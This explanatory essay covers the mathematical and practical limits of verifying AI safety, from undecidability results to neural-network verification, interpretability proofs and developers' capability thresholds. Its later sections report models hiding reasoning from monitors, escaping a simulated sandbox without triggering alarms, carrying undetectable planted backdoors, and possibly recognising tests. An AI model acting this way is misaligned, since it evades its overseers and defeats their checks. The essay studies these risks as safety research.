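
In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who reads each one and decides whether to run it. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Suppose the assistant submits a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it succeeds. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be any computation that may or may not halt, so a gatekeeper who could recognise every safe program could also solve the halting problem.

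The puzzle might be a famous mathematical problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks these numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds an exception. If the conjecture is true, the safe will never open, but the conjecture was still open in November 2026. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, and mathematicians already knew of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Another program searched for a square of a million or more and opened the safe at step 1,001. The longer tests detected this, but no test can detect a violation that happens after the test ends.

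The same trick proves Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about what a program does, rather than how its code is written, when the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm answers any such question correctly for every program. The proof starts with a program that runs forever without doing anything and a second program for which the answer is different. A third program silently works on a puzzle and behaves like the second if it finds a solution. Otherwise it runs forever, like the first. Classifying the third program correctly would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

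"Does it ever give a harmful answer?" is a question of this kind if someone has defined harm exactly. Whether the code is longer than 100 lines is a different kind of question, which a program can easily answer.

### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts a gatekeeper could back with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. For example, the number of steps a program takes to open the safe could serve as a certificate that it does open it. Pérez-Acle considers three rules.

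| Rule | Could certificates cover every violation? | Could certificates cover every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps of a fixed set of runs | Yes | Yes |

Some leaks are easy to confirm because the reports from the two runs differ at a particular place. But the reports may instead match as far as the shorter one goes. If the program has published a number in one run and nothing yet in the other, the second run may be slow or may never publish anything, and no finite record shows which.

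For similar reasons, finite tests can neither refute nor confirm the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. A request that has waited a long time may still get an answer. Now suppose a program responds to request number n by working on a puzzle for n steps. It hangs if it finds a solution and answers otherwise. The program answers every request only if the puzzle has no solution, and a million quick answers do not establish that.

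Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover a whole category of visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is enough to place a program in it. "Never writes to the disk" does not meet this condition. "Records an approval before its first write" can meet it if the rule requires the program to make that record, because later events can't undo it. This helps rule-writers only to a limited extent, because many safety requirements are about things that must never happen.

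Adding more rules wouldn't enable a reliable gatekeeper to certify every safe program. For any gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The gatekeeper can't issue that certificate without certifying an unsafe program, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code, by about 940 characters in four examples.

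An accurate checker that is allowed to abstain still can't approve every program that has the required property. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs the checker on itself and has the property unless the checker approves it. An accurate checker therefore can't approve this program, although anyone who trusts the checker can work out that the program has the property.

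### What a time limit changes

If a program may run for only an hour, a gatekeeper can find out whether it opens the safe by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must, on some programs, take about as many steps as the time limit allows, up to a constant factor. The proof again uses a program that contains the gatekeeper's code. This program runs the gatekeeper on itself, opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. If the gatekeeper finishes well before the deadline, the program has time to make either verdict wrong.

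Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and wrote a hostile program for each. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right. The others failed at every limit; their methods included running the program for half the time, searching its code for the forbidden instruction and flipping a coin. A faster gatekeeper must therefore make mistakes or abstain on some programs, though it may do well on most.

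The time limit only partly helps with chatbots, because Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns a single run on one fixed input. A chatbot's developer can easily cap the length of each answer so that every test finishes, but each prompt needs its own run, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

### Two million random programs

These proofs rely on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. To see how often ordinary programs cause problems, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

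The confidentiality rule, by contrast, wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs however long the test was. Each compliant program it rejected at 4,096 steps published the same endless report in both runs but at different speeds, so one copy was always longer when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is probably right for short random programs, but the error rates exclude programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and those are most likely to contain a hard puzzle. As Pérez-Acle acknowledges, random strings of instructions also have little in common with code that a capable AI system writes for a purpose.

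### One system is not every program

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about procedures that must work for every program. For any single program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. An evaluator still has to find out which, and for the Goldbach program that means settling the conjecture. But the theorems don't prevent an evaluator from proving that a particular system is safe, and the proof takes only one line if the system's code contains no instruction that could open the safe.

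In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this objection to pessimistic readings of Rice's theorem, and call "arbitrary" the key word. No general method can verify an arbitrary AI system, but developers can start from components with a proven property and combine them in ways that preserve it. They can build infinitely many systems this way that all have the property.

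Engineers already use checkers that don't try to judge every program correctly. One example in Pérez-Acle's survey is eBPF, a mechanism for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. A crude check can reject many. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit a system only if it contains no forbidden operation" on all possible machines with three, four and five states. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

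A language model's weights contain no instruction labelled "give a harmful answer", so evaluators can't apply this check to them directly. The check is more useful for the software around the model. If an agent has no tool for sending email and no way to get one, an evaluator can be confident that it won't send email, whatever its weights contain.

Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem show that some questions about a sufficiently expressive AI system have no general method of solution. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use these theorems to argue that any such system will behave in "irreducible and unpredictable" ways. The theorems don't support this conclusion. Python can express any computation, yet anyone can predict what a one-line Python program that prints "hello" will do. An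 AI system could likewise be capable of any computation and still have a few properties that its developers can prove.

### Real machines are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input, then after 2^m steps it must have either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same cycle forever. An evaluator who runs it for 2^m steps will know whether it ever opens the safe, so the question is decidable.

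A decidable question can still take too long to answer. A program with only 100 bits of memory could run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Pérez-Acle's theorem about time limits shows that any gatekeeper that is always right must take exponential time on some of these programs. Melo and colleagues add that verifying a finite computer takes a "much larger computer", which would itself need an even larger one to verify it. That is too pessimistic about memory. Checking a machine with m bits of memory takes only about 2m bits, enough for a copy of the machine and a counter that goes up to 2^m, so the main obstacle is time.

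This turns a theorem-like limit into a worst-case lower bound on work. The bound matters most when a system's designer, or the system itself, is trying to defeat the check. Pérez-Acle's hostile programs contain a copy of the gatekeeper's code, which an ordinary program has no reason to include.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems so that they always halt. Most neural networks already halt on any single calculation, because each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If the input has L bits, an evaluator can in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply a judge, a program that decides whether each output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable".

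Melo and colleagues therefore prefer filtering a system's outputs to certifying the system. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one known to be acceptable. The combined system is then certain to satisfy the judge, without testing. But the guarantee covers only the judge's standard, so an output that the judge accepts could still be harmful. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

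An agent's computation is harder to bound than that of a network that performs one calculation, because the agent may write and run programs, keep notes in files and continue for days. Suppose a mathematician tells an agent to look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and to email her if it finds one. Whether it ever sends the email depends on an open problem, so even an evaluator who understood every weight in the model could not predict it. The agent's memory is finite at any moment, but it can grow to include any storage the agent can reach, so a proof that needs a small fixed bound does not apply. Developers can restore a bound by setting a time limit and a fixed storage allowance. The agent would lose some of its usefulness, but the question could then be answered in principle, though doing so may still take too much computation.

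### All finite machines at once

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that undecidability applies even to finite machines that always halt. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all and only the statements that hold in every finite structure. One such statement is that a queue has a last person, which is true of every finite queue but not of an endless one.

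The proof uses the halting problem. For any program, a logician can write a statement that describes a completed run as a grid, with one row for each step and a final row in which the program stops. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when the program halts, so the statement's negation holds in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts. A procedure that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which no procedure can do.

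Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that an exhaustive search can determine whether any one configuration is safe. A developer who wants to certify one system on known hardware doesn't need an algorithm that works for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system might end up in any configuration. But if its memory has a fixed limit, however large, only finitely many configurations are possible. The theorem therefore applies only if the system can grow without limit, which is the assumption that Melo and colleagues set out to drop.

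A second argument is about self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The paper concludes from this that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless the system stops changing its behavior.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even for a system already known to be safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a safe program is one that gives an answer for every input, and the modification always produces a program that answers at most one input, so the next version is always unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe. It would be easy to construct a better example, in which the current version is harmless and the next version solves a puzzle and then opens the safe. But that would still rule out only a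 method that works for all self-modifying programs. A program that keeps adding facts to its database changes what it does at every step, but all its versions are provably safe if it can never acquire an instruction to open the safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though it makes the system somewhat less capable.

### The certification trilemma

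Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes a claim about certification in general, using three properties that a verification procedure might have:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three, although any two are possible. Two theorems support this, and the first concerns how hard the calculation is. For systems that can carry out any computation, it relies on Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not such systems, so for them the argument relies on a result about common neural networks. Checking whether one of these networks obeys a simple rule on all its inputs is NP-complete. No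 fast general method is known for NP-complete problems, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. This is good support for the trilemma, but it concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to check.

The second theorem has a more serious gap. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers on that set. A tractable procedure can make only finitely many queries, so Agarwal concludes that it must give both systems the same verdict. This is correct for black-box testing, where it is the familiar argument about untested inputs. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, so it could tell the two systems apart by examining them.

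In Agarwal's own example, a system outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and outputs 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal says that finitely many queries can't separate a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06 if all the queries fall outside the gap between them. But a verifier with access to the system's internals can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. Even a black-box tester can separate the two systems with a single query at 0.05, where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This query certifies every aligned system except the one with θ exactly 0.05.

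The trilemma also doesn't answer Agarwal's opening question, whether we could know that an AI system is aligned. Completeness requires a procedure to recognise every aligned system, but a developer needs to certify only one. A procedure that is sound and fast but often inconclusive would be enough if it gave an answer for the developer's system. Nobody has such a procedure for a large language model and a useful definition of alignment, but the trilemma doesn't rule one out.

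### Is a set of measure zero impossible to find?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe AI systems are impossible to find as well as to verify. The argument starts from what the paper calls a paradox: developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but to teach a model to be safe they would need examples that only a complete list of rules could supply. However, people can give good examples without being able to state all the rules. Most people can't state the rules of their own language, yet they can produce thousands of correct sentences and recognise mistakes. Examples of safe behaviour may still leave gaps, which is a good reason for doubt, but this doesn't prove that safe systems are impossible to find.

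Yao's main mathematical claim is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's weights, but the proof contains an error. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so weights chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. Yao defines a network as safe if its safety margin is at least some number ε, and says that the margin varies continuously with the weights. Yao then asserts that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, which is false for any network whose margin is greater than ε. If ε is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3, for example, continuity means that all sufficiently small changes to its weights leave the margin above 0.1, so the safe networks around it fill a region that has volume.

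Yao's own experiment also fits poorly with the claim. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. Random sampling would almost certainly find no members of a set of measure zero. The experiment used a looser definition of safety than the theorem, so it doesn't directly refute the theorem, but it doesn't support it either.

Even if safe systems did have measure zero, training could still find one. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is (w − 3)². Only w = 3 gives no error, and a single point on a line has measure zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of one half, the new weight is

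w − ½ × 2(w − 3) = 3,

so training reaches the right value in one step from any starting point. Training is a directed search, and a calculation about random sampling says little about it.

Yao's separate theorem about training assumes as an axiom that a training path starting outside the safe set almost never enters it, which is very nearly the theorem's conclusion. The axiom is plausible for a typical curve through a high-dimensional space, but developers choose training paths because they lead towards low error. The Transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained to check sums are a practical counterexample to the idea that training can't reach rare solutions. Only one of an astronomical number of possible answer patterns is correct on every question, yet most of the models made no mistakes on the held-out test questions.

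Allowing a small amount of error does not fix the argument either. Yao claims that if perfectly safe systems have measure zero, so do systems that are unsafe on a small enough share of inputs. Every system that meets the strict standard also meets the looser one, but the proof assumes the reverse.

Yao's result about verification is sounder, but it covers less than the paper suggests. It shows that checking a system with m-bit inputs is as hard as the hardest problems in the class coNP, which makes it infeasible in the worst case if P ≠ NP. The proof works by hiding a single bad input, so it applies only if the permitted failure rate is below 2^(−m), one input's share of all possible inputs. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion for powerful systems. For inputs of 30 bits or more, that rate is above 2^(−m), so the theorem doesn't apply. By the rule of three,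 about 3 billion random tests without a failure would support a claim that the system meets that rate, with 95% confidence, if the tests met the rule's other assumptions.

### Limits that rest on cryptography

Some results show that hidden behaviour could escape every feasible test if certain cryptographic problems are hard enough. One is Srivastava's third theorem, about a trigger that depends on a secret. In these cases testing is possible in principle but would take too much computation. The results matter mainly when someone has hidden the behaviour deliberately, and they need careful construction. Yao's cryptographic example, for instance, misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would almost certainly expose it.

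Nobody has proved that the cryptographic problems are hard. People believe they are because years of attempts to solve them have failed, and that belief can turn out to be wrong. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and that they would not publish their methods.

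The announcement therefore doesn't refute this kind of limit in general. A result that depends on one of the weakened problems would lose its support, but outsiders can't yet tell exactly which assumptions have failed. A result that needs only some suitable hard problem could rely on another. Even if a proof's assumption failed, evaluators would not automatically gain a practical test, because random prompts would still be unlikely to include a rare trigger.

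## Does examining the inside of a system remove the limits on testing?

An evaluator who can read a system's weights doesn't have to wait for a rare trigger to appear in a prompt. Most of the proofs about black-box testing no longer apply, because two systems that pass the same tests but behave differently elsewhere must have different code or weights. The evaluator still has to work out what a difference among billions of numbers means for behaviour.

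### Measuring a hidden condition with a probe

A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and reports whether some condition is present. Srivastava considers a probe for the trigger that makes an unsafe system misbehave. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₁ is the share of triggers that it flags and α₀ is the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. A perfect probe has γ = 1, and tossing a coin gives γ = 0. Srivastava's theorem states that an evaluator can estimate the average harm in use to within ε, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, from

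(18/(γ²ε²)) × ln(12/η)

samples of real use and the same number of test samples. Suppose the probe flags 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs, so γ is 0.8. If ε and η are both 0.05, the formula gives about 61,700. The trigger's rarity in tests does not appear in it, so the obstacle in Srivastava's black-box theorems seems to have gone.

Most of this gain comes from the samples of real use, which the black-box theorems did not allow. An evaluator can run the model on these samples, judge the outputs and take the average. The inequality in Srivastava's proof implies that about 740 judged outputs would give the same accuracy without any probe.

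The proof also contains an error. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes leaves out how often the probe flags an input. Suppose triggers make up 20% of real use, and the system fails on all of them and on nothing else. With the same probe, Srivastava's method estimates a failure rate of about 11%, and collecting more samples doesn't correct it. That estimate is nine percentage points too low, while the theorem allows an error of only five.

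The first step of the method is sound, however. If the probe flags a share q of real inputs, the share containing the trigger is (q − (1 − α₀))/γ. For example, if the probe flags 26% of inputs, then (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8, or 20%, contain the trigger. The evaluator can calculate this without judging any answers. A probe can also speed up the search for failures. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, an input that this probe flags is about nine times as likely to contain it as a random one. With a probe that wrongly flagged only one input in 1,000, the factor would be nearly 900.

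All of this depends on γ, which evaluators can measure only on triggers they already know about, such as ones researchers have planted. The real trigger may leave different traces. If the probe flags only 10% of the inputs that contain it, the same rate as for inputs without it, then it flags 10% of all inputs and the formula gives (0.10 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0, even though the trigger is present in a fifth of real use. Srivastava points out that several existing defences make similar assumptions, for instance that triggers form a cluster in the model's internal activity, and adds that a designer can build a trigger that violates them.

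In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that someone can hide a backdoor in a network so that no efficient procedure can detect it, even with access to the complete network and its training data. The proof applies to one simple way of training networks.

### Proofs about every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that doesn't. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, so a proof supports a worst-case claim about the set that sampling could not.

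Many of these networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the user wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit gives at most 1, so a rough upper bound on the output is 2, which is too high. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit gives zero, and if x is negative, the first one does. The output is at most 1 in either case, which completes the proof. The best tools combine more refined bounds with such splitting. If k units could each be on or off, there can be up to 2^k cases.

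In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, in a network. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means finding out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when the example condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such unit for each condition and subtracts their outputs from 1. With extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, its output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

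That is a worst-case result, and verifiers do well on many trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how 13 tools performed on the main track's 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled almost as many.

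The problems included the following.

| Network's task | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule throughout a range of flight situations |
| Recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human | 4,000 | Rewordings of a question get the same classification |
| Classify images with a small Transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label is right even if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
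| Classify images with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label is right after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, appeared in only 18 problems, and a language model with a trillion parameters would be more than 7,000 times as large. Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks, so the small transformers in the table were designed with fewer layers. They label only about 60% of images correctly.

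Researchers have begun to try similar methods on real language models, including GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could alter GPT-2's predicted next token. At the main size of change tested, the method certified that the prediction would stay the same for 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor, which the researchers chose by experiment. A smaller factor raised the share to 54% but also produced some false certificates. The guarantees are therefore partly empirical, and each covers only a single token.

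Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. In one set of image classifiers from the competition, a network that had to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for only 35%. Across all six classifiers in the set, about 5% of 60,000 proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

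Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, which can matter when an output lies very close to the permitted limit. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

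### What would a proof of safety prove?

Even a perfect verifier needs a precise condition to check. For aircraft, a few numbers describe the situation and the rules for turning are easy to write down, but a harmful answer is much harder to define.

One of the competition's image problems shows a common workaround for properties that no simple formula can measure. A network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the designers added a second network to estimate that distance from the image. The tools then try to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. A successful proof would not show that the estimate was accurate. A proof that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer would similarly need a judge of harm, with the same drawback as in Melo and colleagues' output filter.

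For the problem about recognising questions, the designers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all these lists and asked the tools to prove that every point in the box gets the right classification. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a user might come up with a rewording that falls outside the box.

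Whether an answer is harmful can depend on facts outside the text. A table of lethal drug doses could help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone else cause a death. An agent's command to delete files may be routine on one computer and disastrous on another. A proof about the command's effects would therefore need a mathematical description of the computer as well as the model, and faster verifiers would not provide that description.

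### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. Such an explanation can shorten a proof of the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small Transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, and there are about 16.8 million of these for a list of four numbers, each between 0 and 63.

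Suppose a researcher finds that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then check how strongly the network prefers the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs and use the results to bound its accuracy on all the lists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A bad explanation makes this guarantee weaker or the proof longer, but it can't make the guarantee false, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the researcher's interpretation.

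Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network better allowed more efficient proofs about it, though they call the evidence preliminary. Their networks had a single layer and lacked some of the standard parts of a language model. The main obstacle was the many small irregularities in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to assume the worst about each one. If 100 irregularities can each shift a result by up to 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 1. If they are independent and equally likely to push either way, they typically add up to 0.1 or less. Gross and colleagues suggest that it might help to guarantee only the typical case rather than the worst case.

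### Estimating rare failures without running the network

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have been working on estimates of that kind. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages, how values vary together, and higher-order corrections for departures from a bell curve.

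A simple case shows why examining the inside of a system could help with rare failures. Suppose a network's output follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any output above 5 is a failure. A standard formula gives a failure rate of about one in 3.5 million. An evaluator who relied on sampling would need about 10 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

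The researchers proved that, for networks with many units in each layer, their best method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof requires a particular type of unit and a high enough target accuracy. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as the failures became rarer.

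The networks in these experiments had random weights, though, and the accuracy guarantee is an average over random networks. A network with a planted trigger is not a typical random network, so the guarantee does not cover it. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues mention board games and simulated physical environments as cases where developers could write one down, but nobody has one for the inputs that chatbot users send.

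### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is much easier to read than their weights. Developers use other AI models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from evidence such as its actions and outputs.

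This source of evidence is getting weaker. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make systems monitorable were declining. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are declining faster than they expected. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an earlier AISI publication, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade.

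The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes experiments in which the institute's researchers used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do this much silent thinking might plan a harmful action without leaving a written trace. But the test measured mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence about concealed plans.

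The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result shows what they can do, not how often they would do it in normal use.

In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, this model escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of this model's runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes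 that required the most complex actions.

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. No theorem makes the decline inevitable, and developers may be able to train models whose reasoning is easier to follow. Even so, a certificate that relies on written reasoning would need fresh evidence, for each new model, that the reasoning still reveals what matters.

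### How much assurance does access add?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made an early case for white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. They argued that it lets auditors attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it. Gradients, for example, show which changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, so an auditor can search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. A little retraining can reveal a dangerous ability that the model does not normally show. They also wanted auditors to see how developers had built and used the system, including its training data and internal test results. The auditing game run by Marks and colleagues offers weak support for their argument.

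Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that current tools add much assurance when they find nothing wrong. One of the verification competition's benchmarks contains small networks with counterexamples that the designers chose because they are hard to find by gradient search. If such a search can miss a planted failure in a network with fewer than two million parameters, an unsuccessful search in a much larger model is weak evidence that the model has no failures.

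Explanations of a model's internal workings have a similar weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, treats it as an open question how confident researchers can be in an explanation when several descriptions fit the same behaviour. This is the identifiability problem again, with internal activity as part of the data. White-box evaluators have an advantage because they can change part of the network and see which explanation correctly predicts the effect. Experiments that suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested work this way, although they may miss part of the mechanism. AISI also says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

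The two positions are compatible. Casper and colleagues are right that some questions can't be answered without white-box access, but as the sceptics point out, an auditor who can inspect a dangerous difference may still fail to recognise it. An audit with white-box access deserves more confidence than one without. But a certificate must include a probability of error, and nobody yet knows how to calculate how much a clean inspection of a frontier model should lower that probability.

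## What do developers and regulators claim on the strength of finite tests?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing that probability, and regulators increasingly expect them to explain how they decide. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's response to two such requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its claims are much weaker than "this model is safe", and most are conditional.

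### Ruling a capability in or out

OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how much harm they could help people do. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what they could get from tools available in 2021. Before release, OpenAI runs proxy tests for this ability. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a tier.

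The claim that a model can't give such help is a worst-case claim, because it covers every prompt, tool and method a novice might try. A convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Finite tests can support this claim, as long as the test systems were as well protected as real ones.

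Ruling out a capability is harder than showing that a model has it. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of attempts to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do, because better prompts and tools may later draw out more. A lower bound can't by itself show that a model lacks a capability.

The argument still needs a safety margin. Suppose a score of 60% would be worrying and a model gets 40% on 400 questions. Chance could account for about five of the 20 points between them. The other 15 have to cover whatever better prompts, better tools and further training might add, and the 400 answers can't show whether 15 points are enough. OpenAI says that it uses "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say there how large they are. The argument also assumes that the model performed as well as it could under the test conditions, which may be false if it detected that it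 was being tested.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic took the same approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It had not concluded that the model could do so. Saying that a capability can't be ruled out is a claim about the evidence, so it requires no assumptions about untested prompts. Developers made stronger claims when they decided that earlier models did not need the stricter safeguards.

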